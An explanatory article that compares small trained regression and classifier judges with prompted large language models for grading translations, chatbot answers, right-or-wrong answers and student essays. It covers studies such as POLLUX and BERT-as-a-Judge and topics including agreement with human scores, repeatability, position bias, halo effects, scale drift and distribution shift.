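Regression judges should have their best chance against prompted large models in languages those models know poorly, provided someone collects human scores for them. The SSA-COMET project collected such scores for 13 African languages and compared the judges it trained on them with prompted models. Its judges were competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest prompted model in the study, particularly on Twi, Luo and Yoruba. They also clearly beat AfriCOMET, an earlier regression judge for African languages trained on less data.

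The result is impressive for a small model, but it only matches a model that Google has since replaced. It also depends on human scores whose quality varied widely. Before cleaning, the correlation between raters was 0.76 for Twi and 0.25 for Zulu. By Uto's formula, even a perfect judge could then correlate with one rater's scores at no more than 0.87 for Twi and 0.50 for Zulu. A judge with a correlation of 0.45 would be close to perfect in Zulu but mediocre in Twi, so comparing correlations across languages is a poor way to tell where a judge works best.

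Judges of both types still do badly in many languages with little text online. The 2025 contest included *challenge sets*, collections of examples designed to expose weaknesses, and Lavie and colleagues report that judges agreed poorly with people on these sets in such languages. A prompted model doesn't need human scores for training, but researchers still need them to test it. Garland and Berger had no human scores for Northern Sámi and neither speaks it, so they made a test from 2,000 passages by damaging half of them with random punctuation errors, missing or added words and stray source text. A judge that spots this kind of damage may still miss a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. They couldn't tell whether a newer model would handle the language better, so they entered two versions, one of which used GPT-5.6 Terra for Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian.

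Human scores can be hard to get even for widely spoken languages. The 2026 organisers dropped English to Korean from the official list because they couldn't get human scores for it, and English to Japanese because they feared the same would happen.

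## Agreement with people on chatbot answers and student writing

Translation researchers can train a judge on human scores from nearly two decades of competitions. Chatbot answers are more varied, and most kinds have few expert scores. Developers therefore often train small chatbot judges on scores from a large model, so the judges' agreement with people depends partly on how well that model grades.

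### POLLUX: the same models trained two ways

*Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) presents POLLUX, a collection of Russian requests, chatbot answers and expert scores, together with small judges for grading such answers. Each judge has one version that writes its score as text and another with a regression head, so POLLUX is a rare direct test of the two methods on the same models.

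Experts wrote 2,100 requests from scratch for 35 types of task, including literary writing, business letters, summaries and code. Seven chatbots answered them, and experts graded each answer on about 16 criteria, nearly all on a scale of 0 (inadequate), 1 (acceptable) and 2 (excellent). The dataset has about 468,000 individual expert scores.

The team kept all of these for testing. Collecting an equal number for training would have taken the same time and labour, so the team used language models to produce all the training data. Three large models wrote 78,000 requests, and the team kept 26,000 after removing near-duplicates and texts with too little Russian. Fifteen open models answered these requests, and DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, scored the answers and explained each score.

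The two judges started from Russian chatbots with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The written version learned to produce an explanation and a score as text, with cross-entropy loss. The regression version writes an explanation, and then a regression head trained with squared error produces a decimal score. The team expected decimal scores to be closer to the experts' averages.

The strictest test used eight types of task that were not in the training data, such as rewriting code and playing a character. The table gives the Spearman correlation with expert scores, averaged over the seven chatbots.

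| Judge | How it scores | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 0.674 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 0.647 |
| POLLUX, 32 billion parameters | Trained, written score | 0.627 |
| POLLUX, 7 billion parameters | Trained, written score | 0.619 |
| POLLUX, 7 billion parameters | Trained, regression head | 0.602 |
| POLLUX, 32 billion parameters | Trained, regression head | 0.589 |
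| M-Prometheus, 14 billion parameters | Trained elsewhere, written score | 0.019 |

The best small judge's agreement with people came within 0.047 of GPT-4o's and 0.020 of DeepSeek-R1's. The regression head made agreement slightly worse at both sizes. This happened with the answers of all seven chatbots, so the choice of test answers probably isn't the reason, although a second training run might give a different gap.

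M-Prometheus, a multilingual relative of Prometheus, shows that a ready-made judge can fail badly on a new scale and language. Its average score was 3.46 on a scale with a maximum of 2, and its rank correlation was near zero, so it also failed to tell good answers from bad ones.

Every judge's correlation with the experts may be partly due to some criteria usually getting higher scores than others. Experts almost always gave 2 for the absence of repetition and 0 for showing initiative. If the correlation pools all criteria, as the layout of the results suggests, matching this pattern would raise a judge's correlation even if its scores didn't distinguish between answers.

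### What the POLLUX regression heads learned

DeepSeek-R1 supplied the training scores, so POLLUX provides little evidence about regression on human scores. The heads learned to predict the score DeepSeek-R1 would give on average, and a head could do this perfectly and still disagree with the experts.

The judges' low scores suggest that this happened. In the training data, DeepSeek-R1's average scores for the four main groups of criteria ranged from 0.84 to 1.04, while the experts' averages for the same groups on the test answers ranged from 1.30 to 1.48. On the unseen tasks, the experts gave an average of 1.40, and all four POLLUX judges gave between 1.17 and 1.19. DeepSeek-R1 gave those answers an average of 1.84, so the small judges didn't reproduce its high scores. They seem to have learned the usual level of scores for the training answers, which came from other chatbots and may have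 been worse, and then applied that standard to the test answers.

Imitating DeepSeek-R1 more closely would probably not have improved the ranking much, because the larger written judge's correlation with the experts was already 97% of DeepSeek-R1's. Training can average out DeepSeek-R1's random errors, as Uto argues for human raters, but it can't average out a preference that affects all of its scores.

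The regression version of POLLUX also differs from a judge like MetricX-25, which reads a text and returns a number, because its regression head scores the answer after the model has written an explanation. If the model has already written that an answer is excellent, the score is largely determined, so the head's fractional scores may have added little useful information.

Martynov and colleagues also measured how far the judges' scores were from the experts', comparing the regression judges with the experts' mean and the other judges with the experts' most common score. They left out cases where no score was most common. If three experts give 1, 2 and 2, a written score of 2 has no error, while a decimal score of 1.8 has an error of 0.13, even though 1.8 is closer to the experts' mean. The 32-billion-parameter judges had mean absolute errors of 0.479 for regression and 0.483 for written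 scores, but because the targets differ, these errors can't be used to tell which version is better. GPT-4o had the same target as the written-score judge, and its error of 0.335 was clearly lower.

The study also compares the judges with the experts' agreement with each other. For each answer and criterion, the software replaces a randomly chosen expert's score with the judge's and calculates what share of the scores match the most common one. The experts alone reach 0.888. By this measure GPT-4o comes close to replacing an expert, at 0.867, but the small judges do not. Either version of the larger POLLUX judge gets 0.811, and M-Prometheus, whose scores are almost random, gets 0.684. Even that figure is fairly high because the other experts' scores stay in place, which narrows the range of possible results.

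Even so, every judge scored the Russian chatbot T-pro above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the unseen tasks, while the experts preferred Claude. The experts gave Claude an average of 1.57 and T-pro 1.30, whereas GPT-4o gave them 1.74 and 1.76. The larger POLLUX judge is built on T-pro and may favor it, but that can't explain why GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also put T-pro ahead. Formatting might explain it, because the experts rated T-pro's formatting the best of the seven chatbots, and most of the prompted judges in Soumik's tests strongly preferred formatted text.

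### Right or wrong answers: BERT-as-a-Judge

Small trained judges do much better when they only have to decide whether an answer matches a known correct one. Software often checks for a match with fixed rules. It looks for a phrase such as "Final answer:" and compares what follows with the reference, so it can reject "2$" when the reference is "2.00". Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, found that such rules correctly classified only 73% of answers to questions about a passage of text. On multiple-choice questions, the rules placed one of 36 models about 18 places too low.

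Their replacement is an encoder with 210 million parameters that reads the question, the answer and the reference, and returns the probability that the answer is correct. Like a regression judge, it has a backbone and a small head, but it was trained as a classifier, using cross-entropy loss on labels of right and wrong instead of scores on a scale. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a large language model, labelled about a million answers for training.

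The prompted judges received the same question, answer and reference, and had to reply "True" or "False". The table shows each judge's average accuracy across the benchmarks of each type.

| Judge | Multiple choice | Questions about a passage | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-as-a-Judge, 210 million parameters, trained | 98% | 89% | 94% |
| Qwen-3, 600 million parameters, trained | 93% | 89% | 91% |
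| Qwen-3, 600 million parameters, prompted | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion parameters, prompted | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Qwen-3, 14 billion parameters, prompted | 98% | 84% | 95% |
| JudgeLM, 33 billion parameters | 67% | 44% | 61% |

The encoder matched prompted models more than 50 times its size. Using larger versions of Gemma-3 and Qwen-3, with up to 32 billion parameters, or asking the models to reason first brought little further improvement. JudgeLM grades from 1 to 10, and the team counted any score above 5 as "correct", which may partly explain JudgeLM's low figures.

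The small Qwen-3 model helps separate the effect of training from the effect of using an encoder. Training raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 55% to 93%, and the encoder reached 98%, so most of the gain over a prompted small model comes from training. The remaining gap may overstate the encoder's advantage, because Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained both models with the same computing budget, and Qwen-3, which has three times as many parameters, used it up on fewer examples.

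With 100,000 labels, the encoder was already about as accurate on multiple-choice and mathematics questions as it was with a million, though more labels helped it with questions about a passage. Removing the question from its input also mainly affected questions about a passage, where accuracy fell from 89.2% to 84.2%. Accuracy stayed at 93.9% in mathematics and barely changed on multiple choice. For those two types, then, the judge mainly compares the answer with the reference, which a company grading helpfulness does not have.

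### How far the machine labels can be trusted

Nemotron also labelled the test answers, so the encoder could have scored higher by learning Nemotron's mistakes. To check the labels, 11 people made 3,212 judgements, which matched Nemotron's 97.5% of the time. In about a third of the 80 mismatches the answer was ambiguous, and in another fifth the person had misread something.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues derive a formula for converting accuracy against Nemotron's labels, $A_S$, into accuracy against human ones, $A_H$. If the two sets of labels agree on a share $\rho$ of answers, then

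$$A_H = (2\rho - 1)A_S + 1 - \rho.$$

With $\rho = 0.975$, the encoder's 97.7% on multiple choice becomes 95.3%. The formula assumes that the encoder's agreement with Nemotron is unrelated to whether Nemotron is right. A judge trained on Nemotron's labels might break that assumption by copying its mistakes, but changing the labels of 2.5% of the answers can't move any judge's accuracy by more than 2.5 points.

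On multiple choice, the encoder and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 are less than a point apart, so using human labels could reverse their order. The encoder's lead of nearly 5 points on questions about a passage would almost certainly remain. In POLLUX, the labelling model's scores were much further from the experts', so labelling with a model did more harm there.

### The same task with human labels

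In *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures*, Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on human labels to score models' answers to a large set of test questions about images, sound and video. The judge receives only text: the question, the correct answer and the model's answer. The training set had 62,580 examples and the test set had 8,570. The two sets came from different source datasets, so the judge couldn't do well on the test by remembering questions.

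| Judge | F1 |
|---|---|
| RuModernBERT, 150 million parameters, trained | 0.964 |
| RuModernBERT, 35 million parameters, trained | 0.944 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 21.5 billion parameters, prompted | 0.939 |
| T-lite, 7.6 billion parameters, prompted | 0.844 |
| POLLUX, 7.6 billion parameters, no further training | 0.823 |
| Qwen3, 2 billion parameters, prompted | 0.590 |

The 150-million-parameter encoder beat gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by a margin several times the statistical uncertainty. Both models rejected about equally few correct answers, but gpt-oss-20b accepted more wrong ones. Of the answers it accepted, 8.8% were wrong, compared with 4.5% for the encoder. A stricter prompt, tuned on some of the 62,580 labels, might therefore close part of the gap, but the team did not tune the prompted models this way.

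The test is also easier than real grading, because the team kept only answers on which all the human labellers agreed. This removed the ambiguous cases, the ones where a stronger model's knowledge or a longer rubric could have made a difference. The encoder agreed with people on 98.7% of multiple-choice answers and 96% of free-form ones, and its mistakes clustered in answers with complicated formulas or several steps of reasoning.

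POLLUX's result here is another reason to be wary of its training scores. The 7-billion-parameter POLLUX judge was built by training T-lite further, but it did slightly worse than the original T-lite. Training made it stricter, so it accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected 21% of the correct ones, compared with 3% for T-lite. Training it to match DeepSeek-R1's grades for Russian chatbot answers therefore did not make it better at recognising correct answers.

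### Essays and short answers

Schools and testing companies already pay people to mark student writing, so a small essay judge can usually learn from human scores. Much of the research uses ASAP, a public set of school essays from a scoring competition, and its companion set of short answers, ASAP-SAS.

The plain encoder from Choi and colleagues reached an average quadratic weighted kappa of 0.720 on essays, and encoders do about as well on short answers. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025) trained BERT and a newer encoder, DeBERTa, on the ten questions of ASAP-SAS. Their kappas averaged 0.75 and 0.76, and ranged from 0.64 to 0.86 on individual questions. Both models were classifiers that treated each possible mark as a separate category.

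A prompted judge can write a valid mark directly, but Choi and colleagues' judge returns a number from 0 to 1, which the software rescales to the essay set's range and rounds to the nearest valid mark. On a scale from 1 to 5, an output of 0.62 becomes 3.48, which rounds to 3. For TOEFL11, a set of essays by learners of English with only three levels, the software instead compares the rescaled number with cut-offs of 2.25 and 3.75, so 3.48 counts as medium.

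Comparisons with large models on student writing tend to be uneven, partly because the large models get fewer marked answers than the trained models. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the rubric and ten randomly chosen answers for each possible mark, or 40 examples for a question marked from 0 to 3. That is fairer than giving it none, but the encoders could learn from every answer in the training set.

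The comparison also depends on the strength of the prompted model. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) compared a judge built on DeBERTa with GPT-4o mini. The study used GPT-4o mini instead of the full GPT-4o because of cost and carbon emissions, after a check on some of the essay topics showed only a marginal difference in performance. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to write feedback on ASAP essays and to judge feedback, but its prompted baselines for scoring the essays included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were years out of date. A trained judge that beats GPT-4 in a 2026 study may still lose to a current model.

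Kappa itself can also hide a prompted judge's skill. Earlier, the approximation for kappa assumed that the judge's average mark equals the human one. Without that assumption it becomes

$$\kappa \approx \frac{2rs}{1 + s^2 + d^2},$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation, $s$ is the spread of the judge's marks relative to the human spread, and $d$ is the gap between the two averages, in human standard deviations.

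Suppose an encoder trained by squared error has a correlation of 0.76 with the human marks. Its marks have the right average but are bunched together, so $s$ is also 0.76 and kappa is 0.73. A prompted model orders the essays better, with a correlation of 0.80 and the same spread as people, but marks them half a standard deviation too harshly. It appears to be the weaker judge because its kappa is only 0.71, but correcting the harshness would raise that to 0.80.

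This takes few human marks. With 50 marked essays, the standard error of the estimated gap would be about 0.09 standard deviations, small enough to bring kappa very close to 0.80.

### Why the results differ

The small judges did best when they had a correct answer to compare against and only had to mark responses right or wrong. Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing takes little knowledge of the subject, and even the encoder with 35 million parameters did it well. Grading a business plan without a correct answer to compare it to requires knowing what a good business plan contains, and large models have learned more about that.

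However, POLLUX's results for individual task types don't divide clearly between narrow and open tasks. When grading newly written code, the larger judge with written scores missed the experts' most common score by 0.43 points on average, compared with 0.53 for GPT-4o. On summaries, its error was 0.40 and GPT-4o's was 0.13. GPT-4o's leniency probably explains much of this. Experts gave the summaries high scores, so a lenient judge was usually right, while the code varied more in quality.

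The source of the training labels matters more when that source is wrong more often. Nemotron agreed with people on 97.5% of right-or-wrong verdicts, and a small model could learn almost everything it needed from those labels. DeepSeek-R1's scores for open-ended answers correlated with the experts' scores at only 0.647. Machine labels are therefore least reliable for open-ended answers, where human scores are also the most expensive to collect.

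The choice of prompted model can change the gap between trained and prompted models more than anything about the trained one. In Chervyakov and colleagues' test, the best small encoder led the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 0.37 and gpt-oss-20b by 0.025. A current frontier model might close the smaller gap, but it couldn't lead by much, because the encoder's score is already near the maximum. On POLLUX's open-ended tasks, GPT-4o led with a correlation of only 0.674, so its successors have far more room to increase that lead.

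A small judge trained on better scores may also do better. None of these studies trained one on human scores for open-ended chatbot answers and tested it against a current large model that had access to the same scores. The company with 3,000 graded answers needs that comparison and would have to run it on its own data.

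## Consistency across criteria and repeated grading

A judge that agrees well with people on average could still give the egg answer a 4 today and a 3 tomorrow, or grade accuracy much better than clarity. People call several such problems inconsistency, but a judge can have one without the others, so each needs its own test.

| Property | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | An answer gets the same score on a second run. | Grade the same answers several times and compare the scores. |
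| Even accuracy | The judge grades every criterion about equally well. | Compare the judge with people on each criterion, allowing for how well people agree on it. |
| Separation | A false date lowers the accuracy score but not the clarity score. | Compare the correlations between criteria in the judge's scores with those in human scores. |
| Stable scale | A 3 stands for the same quality next month as it does now. | Regrade a fixed set of answers at intervals, and check how people score the answers that get a 3. |

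### Repeated runs

A regression judge with fixed weights does the same arithmetic every time, so it repeats its scores, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. Retraining changes the scores, even when the judge is trained on the same human scores. If an answer's score typically moves by 0.2 points between training runs, an answer at 3.1 could easily drop below a cut-off of 3.

A prompted judge can score the same answer differently from one call to the next because the software may choose its tokens at random. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. Users can't always choose a lower temperature. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judge Luna could run only at a temperature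 of 1.

Norman and colleagues had 16 prompted judges choose between the same pairs of answers three to five times at a temperature of 0. On a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time, the judges averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder test set in which one answer in each pair is objectively correct.

Qwen 3, with 8 billion parameters, was the most repeatable judge (0.992) but one of the worst. It often favored an answer because of its position in the pair. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time, but Qwen 3 chose one position about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, its chance-corrected agreement with the correct answers was 0.289, compared with 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also highly repeatable (0.988) and chose one position about 63% of the time. Soumik found almost no position bias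 in the same Gemini model when both answers were identical, so the size of this bias depends on the test.

A judge that grades one answer at a time can also repeat its mistakes. Tiwari had two small models grade every answer three times. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with human scores. Qwen2.5, with 7 billion, repeated its score for 92.3% of answers and had a correlation of 0.340. The average correlation between pairs of the nine human raters was 0.967, so disagreement among them can't explain the models' low correlations. That is far higher than in most studies of human scores, perhaps because a very small model wrote the answers and its failures were easy to spot.

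Averaging several runs, like averaging over many passages, leaves consistent errors in place. Let $b_i$ be the judge's lasting error on text $i$, and let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the random error in one run. The average of $k$ runs has a mean squared error of

$$\text{MSE}_k = \mathbb{E}[b_i^2] + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}.$$

If the errors that repeat in every run are typically 15 points and the random ones 6, a single run is off by about 16.2 points. Averaging ten runs reduces this only to 15.1 and takes ten times the compute.

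*LLM Judges as Raters* found the same pattern with 12 prompted judges that graded essays three times each. One or two runs were enough for a repeatable score, but even the judges' averaged scores were less accurate than a second trained human rater's on three of the four sets of English essays.

### How consistent people are

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same consistency test. For each question, the judges compared every pair among six answers, in both orders. One measure is the share of pairs on which swapping the order changed the verdict. The other is the smallest number of verdicts, out of 30 per question, that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set.

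| Judge | Changed after swap, easy | Changed after swap, hard | Verdicts to fix, easy | Verdicts to fix, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.2 | 6.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was more consistent than the 20 graduate students who took the test, but the comparison puts the students at a disadvantage. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so their figures include disagreement between people, while Gemini judged both orders. One person who judged the same pair twice would probably have been more consistent than the table suggests. The company could measure how consistent its own raters are by asking them to regrade some answers a few weeks later without seeing their earlier scores.

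A regression judge that scores each answer alone gets a perfect result on both measures, because its scores don't depend on the order of the answers and numerical scores can always be ranked without contradiction. This doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since a program that scored answers by counting their words would also get a perfect result. Consistency is more useful for choosing among prompted judges that compare pairs. Across the 13 models in the study, the share of changed verdicts had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the error rate on LLMBar's deceptive pairs and 0.89 with the error rate on another test set.

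Training usually made judges more consistent. On the hard set, five of six judges that other teams had trained to write verdicts changed fewer verdicts than the models they started from. For the 7-billion-parameter M-Prometheus, the share of verdicts that changed fell from 81.5% to 52.8%. In the POLLUX tests, however, the 14-billion-parameter M-Prometheus's scores had almost no correlation with those of Russian experts, so a judge can still fail on unfamiliar criteria even when training has made another model in its family more consistent.

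### Accuracy on each criterion

A regression judge should do best on criteria with many reliable human scores, because those give it the clearest pattern to learn. A prompted judge should do best where its interpretation of a criterion already matches the raters'. The performance of both can therefore vary across criteria, but raw errors and correlations are poor measures of that variation.

In the scores that Martynov and colleagues collected for POLLUX, experts rated answers on a scale from 0 to 2, giving an average of 1.99 for avoiding excessive repetition and 1.15 for correct results. A judge that always answered 2 would be off by an average of only 0.01 points on repetition. For correct results, no constant score could bring the average error below about 0.85. An error of 0.3 would therefore be very poor on the first criterion and fairly good on the second. Dividing the judge's error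 on each criterion by the error of the best constant score accounts for this difference.

A judge's correlation with human scores depends on how well the human raters agree. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that prompted judges correlated better with people on criteria where people agreed more with each other, such as completeness and helpfulness. It concludes that people and models find the same criteria difficult, but noisy human scores would lower the correlation even if the judge were equally good at every criterion. Dividing each correlation by Uto's limit for a perfect judge accounts for this noise. If the reliability of the human scores is 0.81 for helpfulness and 0.49 for coherence, the limits are 0.9 and 0.7. A judge with correlations of 0.65 and 0.50 would reach 72% of the limit on helpfulness and 71% on coherence, so it would be about equally good at both.

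### Ten criteria for conversations

*Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in a contest to score whole chatbot conversations on ten criteria. The team trained a separate regression judge for each criterion, based on ModernBERT, a 395-million-parameter encoder. The contest organisers provided an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, prompted to grade all ten criteria at once. The table gives Spearman correlations with human scores. The validation column shows results on the graded conversations that the team used to develop its judges.

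| Criterion | Regression, validation | Regression, test | Prompted Llama, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Trust | −0.02 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Skill | −0.09 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| Talent | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Capability | −0.21 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Relevance | 0.79 | −0.10 | 0.23 |
| Avoiding repetition | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Proactivity | 0.79 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Curiosity | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
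| Overall quality | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The contest ranked entries by their average absolute correlation with human scores, which put Llama first with 0.17, against 0.15 for the regression judges. This measure also rewards a judge for giving high scores where humans gave low ones. The team also trained classifiers, which beat Llama on six of the ten criteria by this measure, but their correlations were negative on two of those six, empathy and relevance. When minus signs are kept, the regression judges beat Llama on six criteria, and their averages are almost equal, at 0.13 for regression and 0.12 for Llama.

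The test set had only 120 conversations, so each correlation has a standard error of at least 0.09 and most of the individual wins could be luck. Llama's results varied across the criteria about twice as much as chance would produce, so it was probably better at some criteria than others. The regression judges' results varied about as much as expected by chance.

The regression judges did far worse on the test than in validation on relevance, repetition, proactivity and curiosity, probably in large part because of how raters used the scale. In the training and validation data, the scale for these four criteria ran from 0 to 100, yet most scores lay between 6 and 10, as if many raters had used a ten-point scale. In the test data, all scores lay between 1 and 10. A model could therefore do well in validation, but not on the test, by recognising which conversations came from raters who used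 the longer scale, without learning anything about relevance. The prompted models had no such scores to learn from, apart from a few examples in some prompts, and reached at most 0.19 on these criteria in validation.

### Which summaries are hard to grade

A judge can also find different texts difficult than people do. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied this with SummEval's news summaries. Eight people and 17 prompted models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, scored each summary on four criteria. The team fitted a *many-facet Rasch model* to the human scores and another to the models' scores. It predicts the odds of a score of $c+1$ rather than $c$:

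$$\log \frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ is how strict rater $r$ is, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score well on criterion $d$, and $\tau_c$ is how hard it is to move up from score $c$. The team measured how far the actual scores were from those predicted using these terms. A summary counts as hard to grade on a criterion if this distance is above the median for its group of raters.

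| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for prompted judges |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The prompted judges' scores were most erratic on factual consistency, which requires checking each claim against the article, while people's scores were most erratic on coherence. Estimates of summary quality from people and judges had a Spearman correlation of 0.37, which rose to 0.69 with only the three expert raters and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters. The correlation for difficulty was 0.09 in both cases.

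These figures measure how unpredictable the scores are, not how wrong they are. Prompted judges that agree on a summary's coherence may all be making the same mistake, and people may still disagree about it. A company that sends answers to human raters only when its prompted judges disagree would miss such cases. Cong and colleagues also tried to predict which summaries would be easy for people but hard for the judges, using features such as length and the number of digits and negations. Their predictions had modest success, scoring 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the judges were fairly small, and a frontier model may check facts much better.

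### Keeping the criteria apart

A regression judge learns its raters' halo effect, and it can also conflate criteria that the raters distinguished. If its backbone can detect only whether an answer is good overall, the best prediction for every criterion depends on that one quality, so all the judge's scores will rise and fall together. A prompted judge isn't trained on raters' scores, but its initial overall assessment of an answer can affect every grade it writes.

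The company can test for this by calculating how strongly accuracy and clarity correlate in the judge's scores and in the human scores. It has to allow for noise, because random rater errors weaken the human correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$$

Here $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the human scores on the two criteria. If the true correlation is 0.6 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the human scores will correlate at only 0.3. A perfect judge's scores would correlate at 0.6, which could be mistaken for a strong halo effect.

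This formula assumes that a rater's errors on the two criteria are unrelated. A halo effect in one rater makes them related, which raises the human correlation. To measure the increase, the company can correlate one rater's accuracy scores with another's clarity scores. If accuracy and clarity correlate at 0.55 within one rater's scores but at 0.35 across two raters, the difference of 0.20 comes from impressions that the two raters don't share.

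Neither comparison detects a halo effect that all the raters share. To detect one, the company can add spelling mistakes to 100 answers without changing any facts, then have the judge and some new raters score both versions. Any drop in accuracy scores for the misspelled versions is a halo effect.

POLLUX has an unusually low human baseline, with a correlation of at most 0.13 between any two criteria in the experts' scores. This was partly by design. The team merged criteria that seemed to overlap, and different panels of experts graded different groups of criteria, so one person's impression could not affect every score. Scores on some criteria also hardly varied. Even so, 0.13 is surprisingly low, because the criteria include usefulness and general impression, and the experts' average scores on those two put the same four chatbots at the top. A company where each rater grades every criterion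 should expect much higher correlations, and should compare its judge with its own raters instead of with POLLUX.

*LLM Judges as Raters* measured the halo effect in essay grading with the same kind of Rasch model. It removed the effects of essay quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty, then calculated how strongly the remaining errors correlated across criteria. The comparison planned in advance used different essays for people and judges, and it suggested that the judges' halo effect was at least as strong as that of trained raters. When people and judges used the same rubric, no judge had a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. The study therefore leaves open whether judges are more prone to the halo effect than people. Grading each criterion in a separate call halved the judges' halo effect.

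### Scale points that keep their meaning

A company that keeps a copy of its regression judge can be sure that an answer scoring 3 today will score 3 next year. The same is true if it prompts an open model on its own computers. If it prompts a model through a provider, it depends on the provider to keep the same version running.

Switching to a newer version of a judge model can change the average score. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, and the average shifted in every pair. The largest shift was 133 points on the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national school-leaving exam. A school that switched versions between two year groups could have mistaken such a shift for a change in its students' writing. During the study, the provider withdrew one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4, so the researcher could not use it for the English essays.

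Judges also differ in how severely they grade. On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge scored an average of 219 points higher than the strictest, although all the judges' scores correlated similarly with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). On the English essays, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among judges as among trained raters. Calibrating the judges on essays with human scores removed most of this difference. In the worst case, it cut the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed from 56% to 10%.

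The scale can also differ from one criterion to the next. In POLLUX's training data, DeepSeek-R1 gave answers an average of 0.61 for literacy, close to the 0.57 that experts gave the test answers. But for avoiding unnecessary detail, it gave an average of 0.51, while the experts gave 1.73. The answers came from different chatbots, which may explain part of the gap. But if DeepSeek-R1 was much stricter than the experts about unnecessary detail, a judge trained on its scores will be too, and applying the same correction to every criterion won't fix the difference.

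Feng and colleagues suspected that a judge's standards also shift from one pair of answers to the next. They had a model write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers to that question. Reusing the rubric reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that didn't fit a single consistent ranking by 11.0%. A company that puts the same written rubric in every prompt probably already gets much of this benefit.

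The company can detect a change in the scale by regrading a fixed set of answers on a schedule and after every update. Because the answers stay the same, even a small set can reveal a shift. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, and detecting the smallest change would have taken about 100.

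## Unfamiliar material and texts optimised for the judge

A judge that agrees well with people on this year's answers can misjudge next year's, because new chatbots write differently, users ask about new subjects, and a company may rewrite its rubric. A difference like this between the material used to train or tune a judge and the material it grades is called a *distribution shift*. The problem gets worse when developers use a judge's scores to improve their systems, because the texts then change in whatever way the judge rewards.

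### Why a regression judge gives no warning

A regression judge learns which features went with high scores in its training set, whether or not they were the reason for those scores. Suppose that among the company's 3,000 graded answers, those with links to sources averaged 3.6 for accuracy and those without averaged 2.4, because the more careful chatbots tended to include links. The judge can reduce its training error by giving credit for links. If a new chatbot adds links to every answer, including links to pages that don't exist, the judge will overrate its answers. The error isn't visible in the output, which is still an ordinary number such as 3.4.

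Changing the rubric causes a different problem, because the regression judge has no input for the new rules. Suppose the company decides that a polite refusal, which used to get at most 2 for helpfulness, can now get a 4. The judge will keep applying the old limit until the company retrains it.

The company can give a prompted judge the new rule the same day, but the judge may not apply it well. Overall agreement with people is a weak test of this, because if only 10 of 100 answers are refusals, a judge that ignores the rule can still match people on the other 90. The company should have people regrade some refusals under the new rule and check whether the judge's grades for those answers change as theirs do.

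### Fine-tuned judges in 2024

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested JudgeLM, PandaLM, Prometheus and a similar judge called Auto-J on each other's test sets. On its own test set, Prometheus had a Pearson correlation of 0.864 with the target scores, against 0.742 for GPT-4. On JudgeLM's test set, which requires choosing between two answers, Prometheus was right 25% of the time when it chose directly and 54% when it graded the answers separately. GPT-4 was right 84% of the time, although it had also supplied the labels for that test.

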